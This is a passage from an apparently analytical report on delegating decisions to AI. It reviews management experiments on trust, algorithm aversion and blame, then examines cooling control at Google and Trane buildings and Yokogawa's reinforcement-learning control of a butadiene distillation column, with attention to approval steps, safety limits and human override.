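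A 30 percent weight for the AI system makes sense when the decision is a number. If an operator would set steam at 10 tonnes an hour and the system would set it at 11, the weighted average is 10.3. The weight makes little sense for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a software change. It also doesn't specify a mode of control, because a manager could give the system 30 percent of the weight in every decision or full control of 30 percent of decisions, and the plant would run very differently in each case.

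*Trust and AI weight* also reports two new studies, one of 111 managers considering recruitment and one of 210 considering performance reviews. Managers who trusted AI more were more willing to work with it, and in the recruitment study they also gave it more weight. Both studies used questionnaires about imagined personnel decisions, and they cannot show whether trust led managers to give AI more weight. Managers may also feel differently about using AI to score an employee than about using it to set a valve.

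Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) argue in *Not So Averse After All* that researchers have overestimated algorithm aversion. In the usual procedure, participants make their own forecast and then decide whether to give it up for the algorithm's. Some may refuse simply because they don't want to abandon their own work. To avoid this, Kotzian and colleagues gave participants two ready-made forecasts and asked them to form a judgement from both.

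The first experiment had 138 working participants with an average of 27 years' experience, about a fifth of them in management accounting. Each played a division's head of finance and forecast its sales growth for a fixed fee plus a payment for accuracy. A staff accountant forecast 4.2 percent. A second forecast, of 5.9 percent, came from either another accountant or an AI system. The second source's past record was either as good as the first accountant's or much better (total errors of 7.3 percentage points against 16.7).

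| Second source | Its past record | Average forecast participants gave | Distance moved from 4.2% towards 5.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Equal | 4.66% | 27% |
| Accountant | Equal | 4.70% | 29% |
| AI | Better | 4.71% | 30% |
| Accountant | Better | 4.88% | 40% |

The differences between the four groups are within sampling error, so they show no clear aversion to the AI. Participants leaned towards the first accountant whoever the alternative was, and even a much better record for the alternative barely changed this preference. That looks more like caution about leaving the usual source than distrust of machines.

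Kotzian and colleagues also report that participants noticed a better record when a human had it but not when the AI did. The evidence was thin, because even the effect for humans was significant only at the 10 percent level. If the finding holds, a vendor with an excellent track record can't assume that the plant manager has noticed it.

Other recent work also counts against a general aversion to algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked online participants to evaluate answers to economic questions and found that they did not systematically favour answers labelled as human. Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior managers a hypothetical research-investment decision and concluded that AI advice can lead managers to rely on it too much. A firm that assumes its managers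 are averse to algorithms and pushes them to trust AI more could make overreliance worse.

The largest recent experiment with managers changed their view of AI's effect on jobs rather than of its accuracy. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) recruited about 2,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom in November 2025. All supervised at least one employee, and each was paid $4.40. Each watched one of three two-minute videos, which presented evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it displaces workers, or neutral facts about AI companies.

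The video on displaced workers reduced managers' intention to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two in three viewers scored below the neutral group's average. The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most of the managers already thought well of AI. However, it increased advocacy among managers whose teams made little use of AI.

Merritt and colleagues measured managers' intentions minutes after a video, and no manager had to adopt or cancel anything. Still, concern for jobs influenced these managers more than the business case did, even though it is missing from the criteria that engineers and executives usually list. The video also raised their estimates of AI's risks. When a plant manager says a system is too risky, part of the objection may therefore be about the operators' jobs, which a better safety record won't address.

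### Handing over prices or taking advice

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) compared handing pricing decisions fully to an algorithm with letting people override its advice. The 300 participants were volunteers, not pricing managers, who played the role of firms in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. They earned €18.61 on average, and part of that depended on their profits in the game.

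Two firms sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper firm and would pay at most 4. If both charged 4, they split the market and each earned 120 a round. A firm that dropped to 3 took every customer and earned 180, but only until its rival responded. After each round there was a 95 percent chance of another, so a game lasted about 20 rounds on average. Participants played five games and changed rivals between games.

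The algorithm started at a price of 4 and stayed there as long as both firms charged 4. If the rival undercut it, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4. The rival could never earn more in the long run by undercutting the algorithm than by cooperating. The researchers told participants that the algorithm aimed to maximise their long-run profit, showed them its past results and let them practise against it.

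The experiment had three groups of 100 participants. The first group set prices without an algorithm. The second could hand over all pricing to the algorithm at the start of each game, but could not override it until the game ended. In the third, the algorithm's recommended price was already filled in each round and participants could accept or change it, which is close to an approval step.

Adoption ranged from 45 to 86 percent across the groups and games. Averaged over the five games, about 53 percent chose full handover and about 82 percent chose advice. Adoption then fell with experience, by roughly five percentage points a game under full handover and two with advice. The profits go some way to explaining why:

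| Who used the algorithm | Own profit per round, full handover | Own profit per round, advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 120.00 | 68.66 |
| Own firm only | 57.46 | 60.77 |
| Rival only | 95.22 | 61.49 |
| Neither firm | 50.34 | 70.00 |

Under full handover, using the algorithm paid better on average whatever the rival did, but participants didn't see the averages. A participant who used the algorithm against a rival pricing by hand earned 57.46 a round and saw the rival earn 95.22. In 44 of the 127 markets with this pairing, the rival repeated a cycle of charging 3, then charging 1 while the algorithm also charged 1. This should earn the rival 105 a round, less than the 120 from cooperating, but it left the algorithm's user with only 21.1. Normann and colleagues think these rivals cared more about winning than about money. After such a game, the algorithm's user had an understandable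 reason to set prices by hand in the next one.

Many more participants used the algorithm when they could override its advice, but overriding it reduced their profits. When the algorithm recommended 4, participants in the advice group followed it between 50 and 79 percent of the time, depending on the game. When it recommended 1, between 32 and 43 percent charged more, which delayed its return to 4. As a result, two firms that both took advice earned 68.66 each, over two-fifths less than the 120 they earned when both had handed over completely.

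Normann and colleagues point out that participants in the 2018 forecasting study also made the model's forecasts less accurate by changing them. Overall accuracy still improved, because a good model's forecast, even when slightly worsened, is more accurate than the guess of someone who refused to use the model. The damage was greater in the pricing game, where the average market price by the last game was 3.12 without an algorithm, 2.72 under full handover and 2.22 with advice.

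Customers would have welcomed the lower prices, and a steam valve has no rival, so we can learn little about a plant from the profit figures. The combination of high adoption and poorly timed overrides is more worrying, because an operator might cancel a temporary sacrifice halfway through, such as extra energy use to bring a column back to specification. Retail and house-buying firms provide field evidence on whether people with real stock at risk override any better.

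### Who gets the blame

In the experiments described so far, participants mostly bore their own losses, whereas a plant manager's mistake usually harms someone else, who may want an explanation. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, reproduced this situation in an experiment with 149 participants (average age 23) at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. For about half of them the agent was another person, and for the rest it was a machine programmed to make as many errors as the people in the room.

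Every participant also judged someone else's decision. They could raise or lower that person's pay by up to €4, and they set an amount in advance for each combination of success or failure with own work or delegation. Average rewards were positive even for failure:

| What determined the payment | Reward after success | Reward after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Own work (human-agent group) | €2.03 | €0.73 |
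| Delegated to a person | €2.09 | €0.83 |
| Own work (machine-agent group) | €2.38 | €0.85 |
| Delegated to a machine | €2.70 | €1.30 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine received 44 cents more than those who had relied on their own work, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a person brought no significant advantage. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame more easily to machines than to other people.

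The result is fragile because it was the only significant one of four such comparisons, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4 percent of the time. It is also small next to the effect of the outcome, since failing after delegating to a machine still cost €1.40 compared with succeeding. A manager who expects to escape blame because the AI system made the decision would be relying on the smaller of these two effects.

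The participants themselves didn't seem to exploit it. Fifty-six percent delegated to the machine and 46 percent to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who thought they had made more errors were more likely to delegate. They seem to have based the decision mainly on who would do the job better.

Other people do appear willing to pay to avoid a decision. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2024) offered almost 600 Prolific participants a choice between two bets on a coin, one paying on heads and the other paying the same on tails. An expert could do no better than guess, yet a surprisingly large share paid a fee to use an earlier participant's choice instead of making their own. Freer and colleagues interpret this as a wish to have someone else to blame, though it could equally be a dislike of choosing. The experts were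 human and the money was the participants' own, so this is only indirect evidence about handing decisions over to AI.

A manager's concern for reputation can also discourage handing control to AI. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a worker who has private information and sees an algorithm's forecast. Never overriding the algorithm would make the job hard to justify, so the worker sometimes overrides it even when it is more accurate, and does so more when it is more uncertain. The model does not assume an irrational dislike of machines. The result is theoretical rather than experimental, but it would explain why an operator might keep adjusting a steam target that was already right.

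Kotzian and colleagues looked for a related effect among practitioners. The participants presumed that their superiors were more sceptical of algorithms than they were themselves, but this made no difference to how much they used the AI forecast. However, the superiors were hypothetical and could not promote or dismiss them.

In a real organisation, the person who answers for an error may not be the one who chose the system. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes middle managers who remain responsible for decisions made with algorithms that others introduced and that they only partly understand. A plant manager in that position, like the chief data officers in Dataiku's poll, has a personal reason to keep the approval step. A better algorithm alone would not remove that reason, so an executive who wants to drop the step would have to change who answers for the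 result, in writing and before the first failure.

### From a few euros to a plant

Refusing the better algorithm cost students 40 cents on average in one of the stakes experiments and 10 cents in the other. With so little to lose, they may have refused mainly to express an opinion. A manager who had to give up $100,000 to make the same choice might reconsider, or might hold to it more firmly because a visible AI failure could end a career. The experimental payments are too small to show which. Filiz and colleagues expected that paying €8 instead of €4 would make little difference, and they are probably right, but the gap between €8 and the cost of a ruined compressor is much larger.

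Hardly any participant could finish with less money than they had on arrival. The company that might go bankrupt existed only on a screen, and an unlucky card stood for a failed MRI reading. In the rule for dropping an approval step, R is the loss that nobody can undo, and it was zero for the person choosing. Such experiments can show how people respond to a description of an irreversible loss, but people who actually face one may behave differently.

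The odds in these experiments were also unusually clear. Plant managers rarely know a system's error rate, so some refusals that count as aversion in the laboratory would be ordinary caution in a plant. Results came within a round or by the end of the session, whereas an error in running a column can take hours to show.

Repeated use could make people more or less willing to rely on an algorithm. Most of these experiments offered a single choice about whether to use one. The pricing game offered five, and adoption fell over them, but participants faced rivals who exploited the algorithm. Operators who watch an AI run a column well through a winter and a change of feed might become more willing, or even too willing, to let it run without intervening.

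None of these experiments varied detection time or the quality of the fallback. A more useful experiment would describe the same $50,000 error to plant managers but vary whether the plant could reprocess the product, whether the error was detected by an alarm within a minute or by a laboratory result the next day, and whether the plant still had operators who could run the column by hand.

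## Cooling systems at Google and in commercial buildings

By August 2018, an AI system was running the cooling in several of Google's data centres without an approval step. The operators had worked with an earlier version that only gave recommendations, and they had wanted the move to automatic control. Unlike the participants in the experiments, they were responsible for real equipment and would have had to deal with any failure.

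### Advice that took too much work

Servers give off heat, which a data centre removes with pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large machines that refrigerate water). Google began applying machine learning to this equipment around 2014. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the system that Google developed with its AI laboratory, DeepMind.

Google trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two further sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit.

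In a live test, PUE fell sharply when the team turned the recommendations on and rose again when it turned them off. Evans and Gao reported that cooling used 40 percent less energy, which reduced the building's overhead, the part of PUE above 1, by 15 percent. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) put the industry's average PUE at 1.52. At that level, cutting the overhead by 15 percent would save about 5 percent of a building's total energy.

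People still had to carry out the recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators said they had learned from the system, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment. But following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and operators wanted to know whether Google could get similar savings without that work.

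In the rule for dropping an approval step, this complaint concerns c, the cost of each review. The earlier system's track record probably mattered too. Google executive Joe Kava said that managers had relied on it and had few concerns about delegating more, according to ACR Latinoamérica's *Google uses artificial intelligence to control cooling in data centers*.

In the 2015 forecasting experiments, seeing an algorithm at work made people less willing to rely on it. According to Google, its operators became more willing to rely on its cooling AI after seeing it work. Unlike the participants, the operators had a reason to hand over control, because keeping it meant more work for them.

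An operator who had to approve each action might also have rejected some of the best ones as mistakes. In written answers quoted in Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao said the AI had suggested reducing the water flow that helps carry heat away, where conventional logic favoured increasing it.

### One five-minute cycle

Under direct control, the system repeats the same steps every five minutes:

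1. The AI, which runs in the cloud, collects a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. It discards actions that would break a safety limit or in which it has little confidence, then chooses those with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen actions against its own limits.
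5. If they pass, the local system carries them out.

That makes 288 rounds of decisions a day, the same as for the steam target, but an error could cost far more. Donnellan and colleagues asked 77 data-centre operators what their most damaging recent outage had cost. Fifty-two percent said between $100,000 and $1 million, and 19 percent said more. The outages had many causes, most commonly power problems.

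If a cooling error causes a $500,000 outage, a review costs $5 and the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors, dropping the review saves money only if fewer than one decision in 60,000 contains such an error. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 180,000 decisions without an error, or 625 days at a single site, so a good record alone is a slow way to justify direct control. A company with many data centres can collect the decisions faster, although sites that run the same software may fail together.

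### What the eight safety mechanisms do

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms. They don't sort them by criterion, so the last column is an interpretation:

| Mechanism | What it does | Criterion it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions in which the AI has low confidence | Chance of error |
| Two-layer verification | Checks actions against limits in the cloud and again on site | Chance of error |
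| Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken safety limits | Detection time |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud AI and the site in contact | Detection time |
| Automatic failover | Moves to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit | Reversibility |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | Reversibility |
| Backup rules | Run the cooling when the AI is off | Reversibility |
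| Human override | Lets an operator overrule the AI at any time | Reversibility |

The on-site check is valuable because it doesn't depend on the cloud system working properly. But both checks can enforce only the limits that someone thought to write down. An action that wastes energy within those limits would pass both, and the monitoring would not flag it either. Such an error costs fairly little, which may be why Google could tolerate it.

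Smooth transfer matters because an abrupt change of controller can itself upset a plant.

Google also had an unusually good fallback. When operators leave AI control, the older on-site rules take over, so nobody has to remember how to choose every setting. On Yokogawa's butadiene column, by contrast, the older method relied on experienced staff to adjust valves by hand. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) describes concerns about how AI tools will affect data-centre staff. Written rules don't decay through lack of practice, although engineers must update them when the equipment changes.

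The last four mechanisms can undo a setting, but not any loss of service it has already caused. They make an error reversible only if they act before the servers overheat, so they depend on the monitoring.

### Narrower limits and smaller savings

Google also reduced the risk by narrowing the operating limits when it moved to direct control. Gamble and Gao describe this as trading some energy savings for safety and reliability.

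At launch, the system was 12 percent more efficient than the historical baseline, measured by energy needed per unit of cooling. About nine months later, the improvement was around 30 percent.

This 30 percent can't be compared directly with the 40 percent of 2016, because the earlier figure came from tests of cooling energy at one live data centre, while the later one is an average for efficiency across several. Google clearly gave up some savings when it moved to direct control, but the amount is unknown because neither announcement includes an estimate of what wider limits would have saved at the same sites.

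Gamble and Gao attribute the rise from 12 to 30 percent to training data, which grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million examples. Weather may also have contributed, since the period included a winter. The Google operator Dan Fuenffinger was impressed by how the AI used winter conditions to produce colder water.

Google planned to widen the limits later, as the technology matured, so the improvement doesn't seem to have depended on wider limits. This is a reason for managers to start with narrow limits, because the first month's savings may be much smaller than what the system can achieve within them.

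### Trials in two buildings

DeepMind and Google next tested direct control outside Google's buildings, with Trane Technologies, a provider of building-management systems. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report trials at a university plant that cooled several campus buildings and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Cooling demand at both sites changed with the number of people inside, which made them harder to control in that respect than a Google data centre.

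The AI and Trane's existing rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days for about three months at each site. The researchers left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, while keeping occupants equally comfortable. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the AI would probably save more energy at an average plant.

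This is stronger evidence than Google's comparison with its own past, because both controllers faced nearly the same weather. The savings again grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for improvement may have contributed. The AI saved more when it was cool and the load was low, because equipment running near its maximum leaves the controller few choices.

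Alternating controllers daily also kept the old one usable as a fallback. A controller that runs the plant every other day can't deteriorate unnoticed, and the staff see it working. Few firms would alternate daily on a permanent basis, because they would lose half the savings, but running the old controller for an occasional day would cost little.

The old controller ran the cooling system by default, and the AI could take over only after the building's operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old controller automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. DeepMind and Google's team, or Trane, could also turn the AI off by hand if its choices made them uncomfortable. Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume control.

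### Predicting a violation

The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. It could guarantee that it met the action constraints, such as keeping a chiller's temperature setting between 40 and 52°F, by choosing only allowed actions. For the sensor readings, it could only predict whether it would stay within the limits, because a water temperature half an hour from now also depends on the weather and the building.

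In each cycle, the system considered up to about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each one, and the spread of their predictions (the standard deviation) served as a measure of uncertainty. The system rejected a combination if

predicted reading + standard deviation > limit

Suppose the limit for a water temperature is 45°F and the average prediction for an action is 44.5°F. The system adds the standard deviation to the average, so it keeps a larger margin from the limit when the prediction is less certain. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, the total is 44.8°F and the action remains an option. If it is 0.7°F, the total is 45.2°F and the system rejects the action.

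From the remaining actions, it usually chose the one with the best predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 percent of cycles, it tried a promising but uncertain action to learn from the result. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 14 experiments a day on a working building. The constraints still applied to these experiments, but a manager who agrees to direct control should know whether the system runs them.

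It is not clear whether Google's own controller used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions which choices work best over time. Luo and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning and describe its core algorithm as similar to Google's. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count Google's controller as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. It might have used predictive control, which forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best.

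Luo's team included researchers from DeepMind and Google, so their description of the two systems as "similar" is good evidence that the systems were related, though the word allows for differences. Gamble and Gao mention removing uncertain actions but not deliberately trying them.

The trials also exposed a problem with judging an AI by its predictions. The old controller had followed fixed rules, so the historical data contained little variation in its actions. A model trained on these data could predict well from the weather and the load alone, but it would then be useless for choosing a setting. The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

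### Managers could recognise a violation but not price it

Partly for the managers' benefit, Luo and colleagues used a finite horizon, which counts energy use over a fixed period and ignores what comes after. Reinforcement learning often uses discounting instead, which gives each later result a little less weight than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, for example, a result almost six hours away counts half as much as one now.

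They did so because facility managers found it easier to understand, and also for technical reasons. A manager can check a prediction of energy use over the next 15 minutes against a meter, but checking a discounted sum is much harder.

Pricing a violation was more difficult. Everyone accepted that sensor readings might occasionally go slightly over a limit. One way to build this into the system is to add a penalty to the energy bill:

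total cost = energy cost + penalty × size of violation

If the penalty is $20 per degree per hour, the system would let the water run one degree too warm for an hour to save $25 of electricity, but not to save $15. Luo and colleagues found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". Instead, they set limits, filtered out actions predicted to violate them, and adjusted the system by hand where that wasn't enough.

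This is a problem for any decision rule based on average loss, including the one for dropping an approval step, because l and R are prices of this kind. If people who know a building well can't easily say what one warm hour costs, executives who quote a precise figure for a rare failure may be guessing. Setting a limit is easier, but it also implies a price, because a strict limit means that no available saving is worth a violation, which the managers didn't believe either.

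Even writing the limits took a lot of work. Facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, leaving the AI with no permitted action. Several times, the team found that the old controller was breaking the limits written for the AI, and worked with Trane to relax them. Some limits were too tight for either controller to meet. A manager writing limits for an AI system could avoid some of these problems by first checking how often the existing controller would have broken them.

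The AI also had less control over decisions with longer-lasting effects. It chose most settings by looking 15 minutes ahead. Fixed rules determined how many chillers to run, because chillers weren't supposed to turn on and off more than once every two hours. The trial left out the chillers' rotation order, which could change only every few weeks. The researchers set these limits because long-term effects are hard for a model to learn. A manager worried about reversibility would probably have set the same ones.

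### Cooling control in 2025 and 2026

Google's detailed public account of its controller dates from 2018, so it is unclear how far the company has since widened the limits. Elsewhere, most data-centre operators still say they would not allow direct control. In the spring of 2026, Donnellan and colleagues asked which operational decisions they would let an adequately trained AI make. Of the 613 who answered:

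- 71 percent would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms
- 65 percent would use it for predictive maintenance
- 31 percent would let it control settings such as cooling temperatures within set ranges
- 16 percent would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment
- 9 percent would not allow any of the listed uses

The 31 percent figure is the closest to what Google did in 2018. It was 35 percent in 2025, but the fall could be due to chance. The question did not specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues think many answers reflect reports about consumer chatbots. They also note that companies with relevant experience tend to keep their results private to protect a competitive advantage, so other managers have no track record to examine.

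Uptime Institute, writing about its 2025 survey, reported that some of the most advanced pilots were at cloud companies and colocation providers, which house other firms' servers. These companies publish efficiency figures that outsiders scrutinise, and they can repeat a success at many sites. They can also apply what they learn at one site to the next, as the team in the Trane trials did when data problems at the first building led to a checklist that made the second much quicker. The owner of a single building has to do all that learning but can use it only once.

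The likely savings are also hard to judge. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still calls Google's 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 17.9 percent cost reduction from predictive control at Google and energy savings of 14 to 21 percent from reinforcement learning at a working data centre. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning at a tropical site saved only 5.5 percent at part load and 3 percent at full load. This fits the Trane trials, where heat and heavy loads left the AI less room to improve.

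*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments lags behind the development of algorithms. New trials may provide more evidence. NTT Data, a Japanese IT company, and the air-conditioning maker Daikin planned to start testing AI control of data-centre cooling in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. Honeywell has introduced AI agents for buildings that can "autonomously coordinate actions", with a pilot at a campus of the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). That phrase could mean that the agents control equipment directly or that they coordinate actions after a person approves them.

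Jim Gao, who co-wrote both Google announcements, now runs Phaidra, a company that sells AI for data centres. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Phaidra agreed to supply its Prism system to the data-centre operator Aligned. Prism is "read-only", so it can flag early signs of a fault and suggest a response, but staff have to make any change. It covers electrical power as well as cooling, and a wrong action on the power side could be more serious than a poor water temperature. If Aligned records which suggestions its operators follow and how they turn out, it will have the kind of track record that Google's managers had before they gave up the approval step.

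## A distillation column run by AI at a Japanese chemical plant

In January 2022, JSR Corporation gave an AI system from Yokogawa direct control of two valves on a distillation column at its chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. No automatic controller could do the job, so operators had been setting the valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Google's operators, by contrast, could fall back on automatic rules that already ran the cooling. JSR's synthetic-rubber business became a separate company, ENEOS Materials, in April 2022. The AI was still running the column in 2026.

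### Two valves that conventional control could not manage

The column produces butadiene, a raw material for the synthetic rubber in tyres and seals, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. It runs partly on waste heat and partly on steam, which costs money. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady, because fluctuations could lower the product's quality, and use as much waste heat as possible to avoid wasting energy on extra steam.

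The plant's staff had already tried to automate the valves, they explained in *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview published by the vendor, Yokogawa. An ordinary controller moves a valve according to how far a reading is from its target. According to Yokogawa (2022), such controllers work poorly when several things change together, such as the weather and the raw material. More advanced controls use a mathematical model to predict how a plant will respond, but they work poorly during rapid vaporisation or a large change in the feed. At Yokkaichi, rain or snow could change the air temperature quickly enough to upset the column.

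That left the operators, who had to adjust the valves every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. One person could not work both valves at once, and any disturbance meant extra adjustments. As at Google, the people doing the work had a reason to hand it over, and the staff told Yokogawa that everyone wanted to automate it.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports how Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, explained the choice of column at a Yokogawa conference. The company looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action, had a clear aim and useful data, and could offer noticeable gains in stability, quality and energy use. It did not want to replace conventional controls where they worked well. This choice lowered the standard the AI had to meet, because it only had to do better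 than operators adjusting two valves, rather than a well-tuned controller.

### What the controller learns

Yokogawa developed the system with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It uses reinforcement learning and was trained on a simulated column. In each trial, it chose positions for the valves, the simulator calculated how the column would respond, and a formula called the reward function scored the result. Over many trials, it learned which valve positions tend to produce good scores later, given the current sensor readings. The finished control model uses readings from the plant to set both valves.

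The Yokkaichi system moves the valves itself, without a conventional controller in between, whereas the AI in the earlier steam example only chose a target.

The reward function determines how the system balances competing aims. In an invented example, it deducts 1 point for each percentage point the level is off target and 2 points for each tonne of steam used per hour. Being 1 percentage point off target while using 5 tonnes of steam per hour scores −11. Being 3 percentage points off while using 3 tonnes scores −9, so the system lets the level drift to save steam. If engineers raise the deduction for the level to 3 points, the scores become −13 and −15, and the system uses more steam to keep the level closer to target.

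In Yokogawa's announcement that the plant had formally adopted the AI, Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, called the design of this function the key to reinforcement learning. The designer has to decide how heavily to penalize an unsteady level, and managers in the Trane trials found similar penalties hard to specify. At Yokkaichi, fixed rules also limited what the AI could do, so a badly chosen penalty could waste steam or product but would have been less likely to cause an accident.

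The Trane system deliberately tried uncertain actions on working buildings, whereas the Yokkaichi system did its early learning on the simulator, and engineers refined it using plant data. Starting on a simulator is safer for the column, but errors in the simulator can carry over into what the AI first learns, which made the next stage important.

### From simulator to live valves

The project ran from August 2020 to February 2022 and reached direct control in three steps:

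1. Engineers built a simulator from the column's design information and real plant data, and the AI learned on it.
2. Engineers compared the AI's choices with past records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. Operators reviewed the settings it proposed and typed those they accepted into the plant's control system.
3. The AI set the valves itself. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and the plant had a plan for AI malfunctions.

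The second step, advisory mode, lasted six months, according to Control Global, compared with the one or two weeks in Imubit's account of a typical installation. If the AI's behaviour was difficult to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the team returned to training the AI. Using live data, the team checked whether control was stable, the product met its specification and veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. The last check gave operators more influence than the OSHA rule on process changes does.

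Adjusting the column every 15 minutes for six months takes about 17,500 rounds of decisions. If none of them contained a serious error, and if the decisions were independent, managers could be 95 percent confident that the rate of serious errors was below about one in 5,800. But the decisions weren't independent, because conditions were nearly the same from one adjustment to the next. It would be more useful to know how often operators rejected the AI's settings and who turned out to be right, but the published accounts don't include this information.

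Manual entry still required someone to attend to the column every 15 minutes, so the AI saved almost no work until the plant dropped that step. Typing in two settings one after the other may also lose some of the benefit of moving both valves together.

The managers had advantages that few other plant managers will have. Masataka Masutani, who ran production engineering, had worked with Yokogawa's project leader on a committee that wrote guidelines for Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry on assessing the reliability of AI in plant safety. In March 2021, ten months before live control, FDMA (2021), a document from Japan's fire and disaster agency, included the Yokogawa and JSR project among seven worked examples of such assessments. The ministry also subsidised the trial.

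### Thirty-five days, then more than four years

Live control began on 17 January 2022 and ran without interruption for 35 days, until 21 February. All the product met its specification, and Yokogawa reported that the system "basically" needed only monitoring. The weather included snow, but the run did not test how the AI would handle summer weather.

The trial resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and the feed's composition changed daily. In March 2023 the two companies announced that the plant had formally adopted the system. Sakura said in 2026 that the system had been in routine production for more than four years without problems related to the model.

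If the AI acts at least as often as the operators did, four years amounts to about 140,000 rounds of decisions. If none of them led to a serious error, that would support an error rate below about one in 47,000, compared with one in 1,100 for the 35-day run alone. The routine operation since 2022 is therefore much better evidence than the run that made the headlines.

Changes to the software complicate this record, because a manager who relies on it needs to know which version produced it. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa presented the control model's continued use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown as a strength. In the later interview, the company described a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both accounts can be true if "the same model" means one that did not need training from scratch.

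The best-known result is a 40 percent cut in steam use. This is relative to the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control, not to the total energy use of the column or the plant. In a hypothetical column that needs 100 units of heat and gets 70 from waste heat and 30 from steam, a 40 percent cut in steam would mean switching only 12 of the 100 units from steam to waste heat.

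The comparison at Yokkaichi is also weaker than the one in the Trane trials, where the AI and a tuned controller ran on alternate days. It was between a year of AI control and earlier manual operation, so differences in weather, feed and production could have affected the result. Those differences would not easily explain a 40 percent reduction, however.

Even a perfect version of this comparison would not show a manager how much steam is saved by dropping the approval step. In January 2022, the alternative to direct control was having operators enter the AI's settings, which would already have captured part of the saving. Nobody has published the steam use from those six months.

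### Why managers had no worries and operators telephoned

When Yokogawa asked the production team whether they had been concerned about AI controlling a real plant, they said they had "no worries at all", because the plant had safety instrumentation and, if anything went wrong, "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". The DCS, or distributed control system, is the network of computers and screens operators use to run the plant.

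The first reason is that a safety instrumented system, which engineers design to its own standards, mainly reduces the irreversible loss (R in the rule for dropping an approval step). It does little to reduce ordinary losses, because a column can produce a tank of impure butadiene without coming near a dangerous condition. Sakura put the principle more carefully, saying the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

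Being able to stop the AI makes the decision to use it reversible, but this was a stronger reason to use it in 2022 than it is now. "Normal" operation of these valves meant an experienced person setting them by hand. Everyone on shift could do that in 2022, after years of practice, but an operator who joined in 2024 may hardly ever have done it. Masutani gave the retirement of experienced staff as one reason for welcoming the AI, but those retirements also weaken the fallback. The plant has a second fallback for software changes, since the team said it could return to the current model if a new one failed.

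During the 35 days, operators called one member of the team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. He said they were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had already spent six months reviewing the AI's settings and typing them in. Apparently, either this advisory mode had not prepared them for watching the valves move by themselves, or the AI behaved differently once it could move both valves at once.

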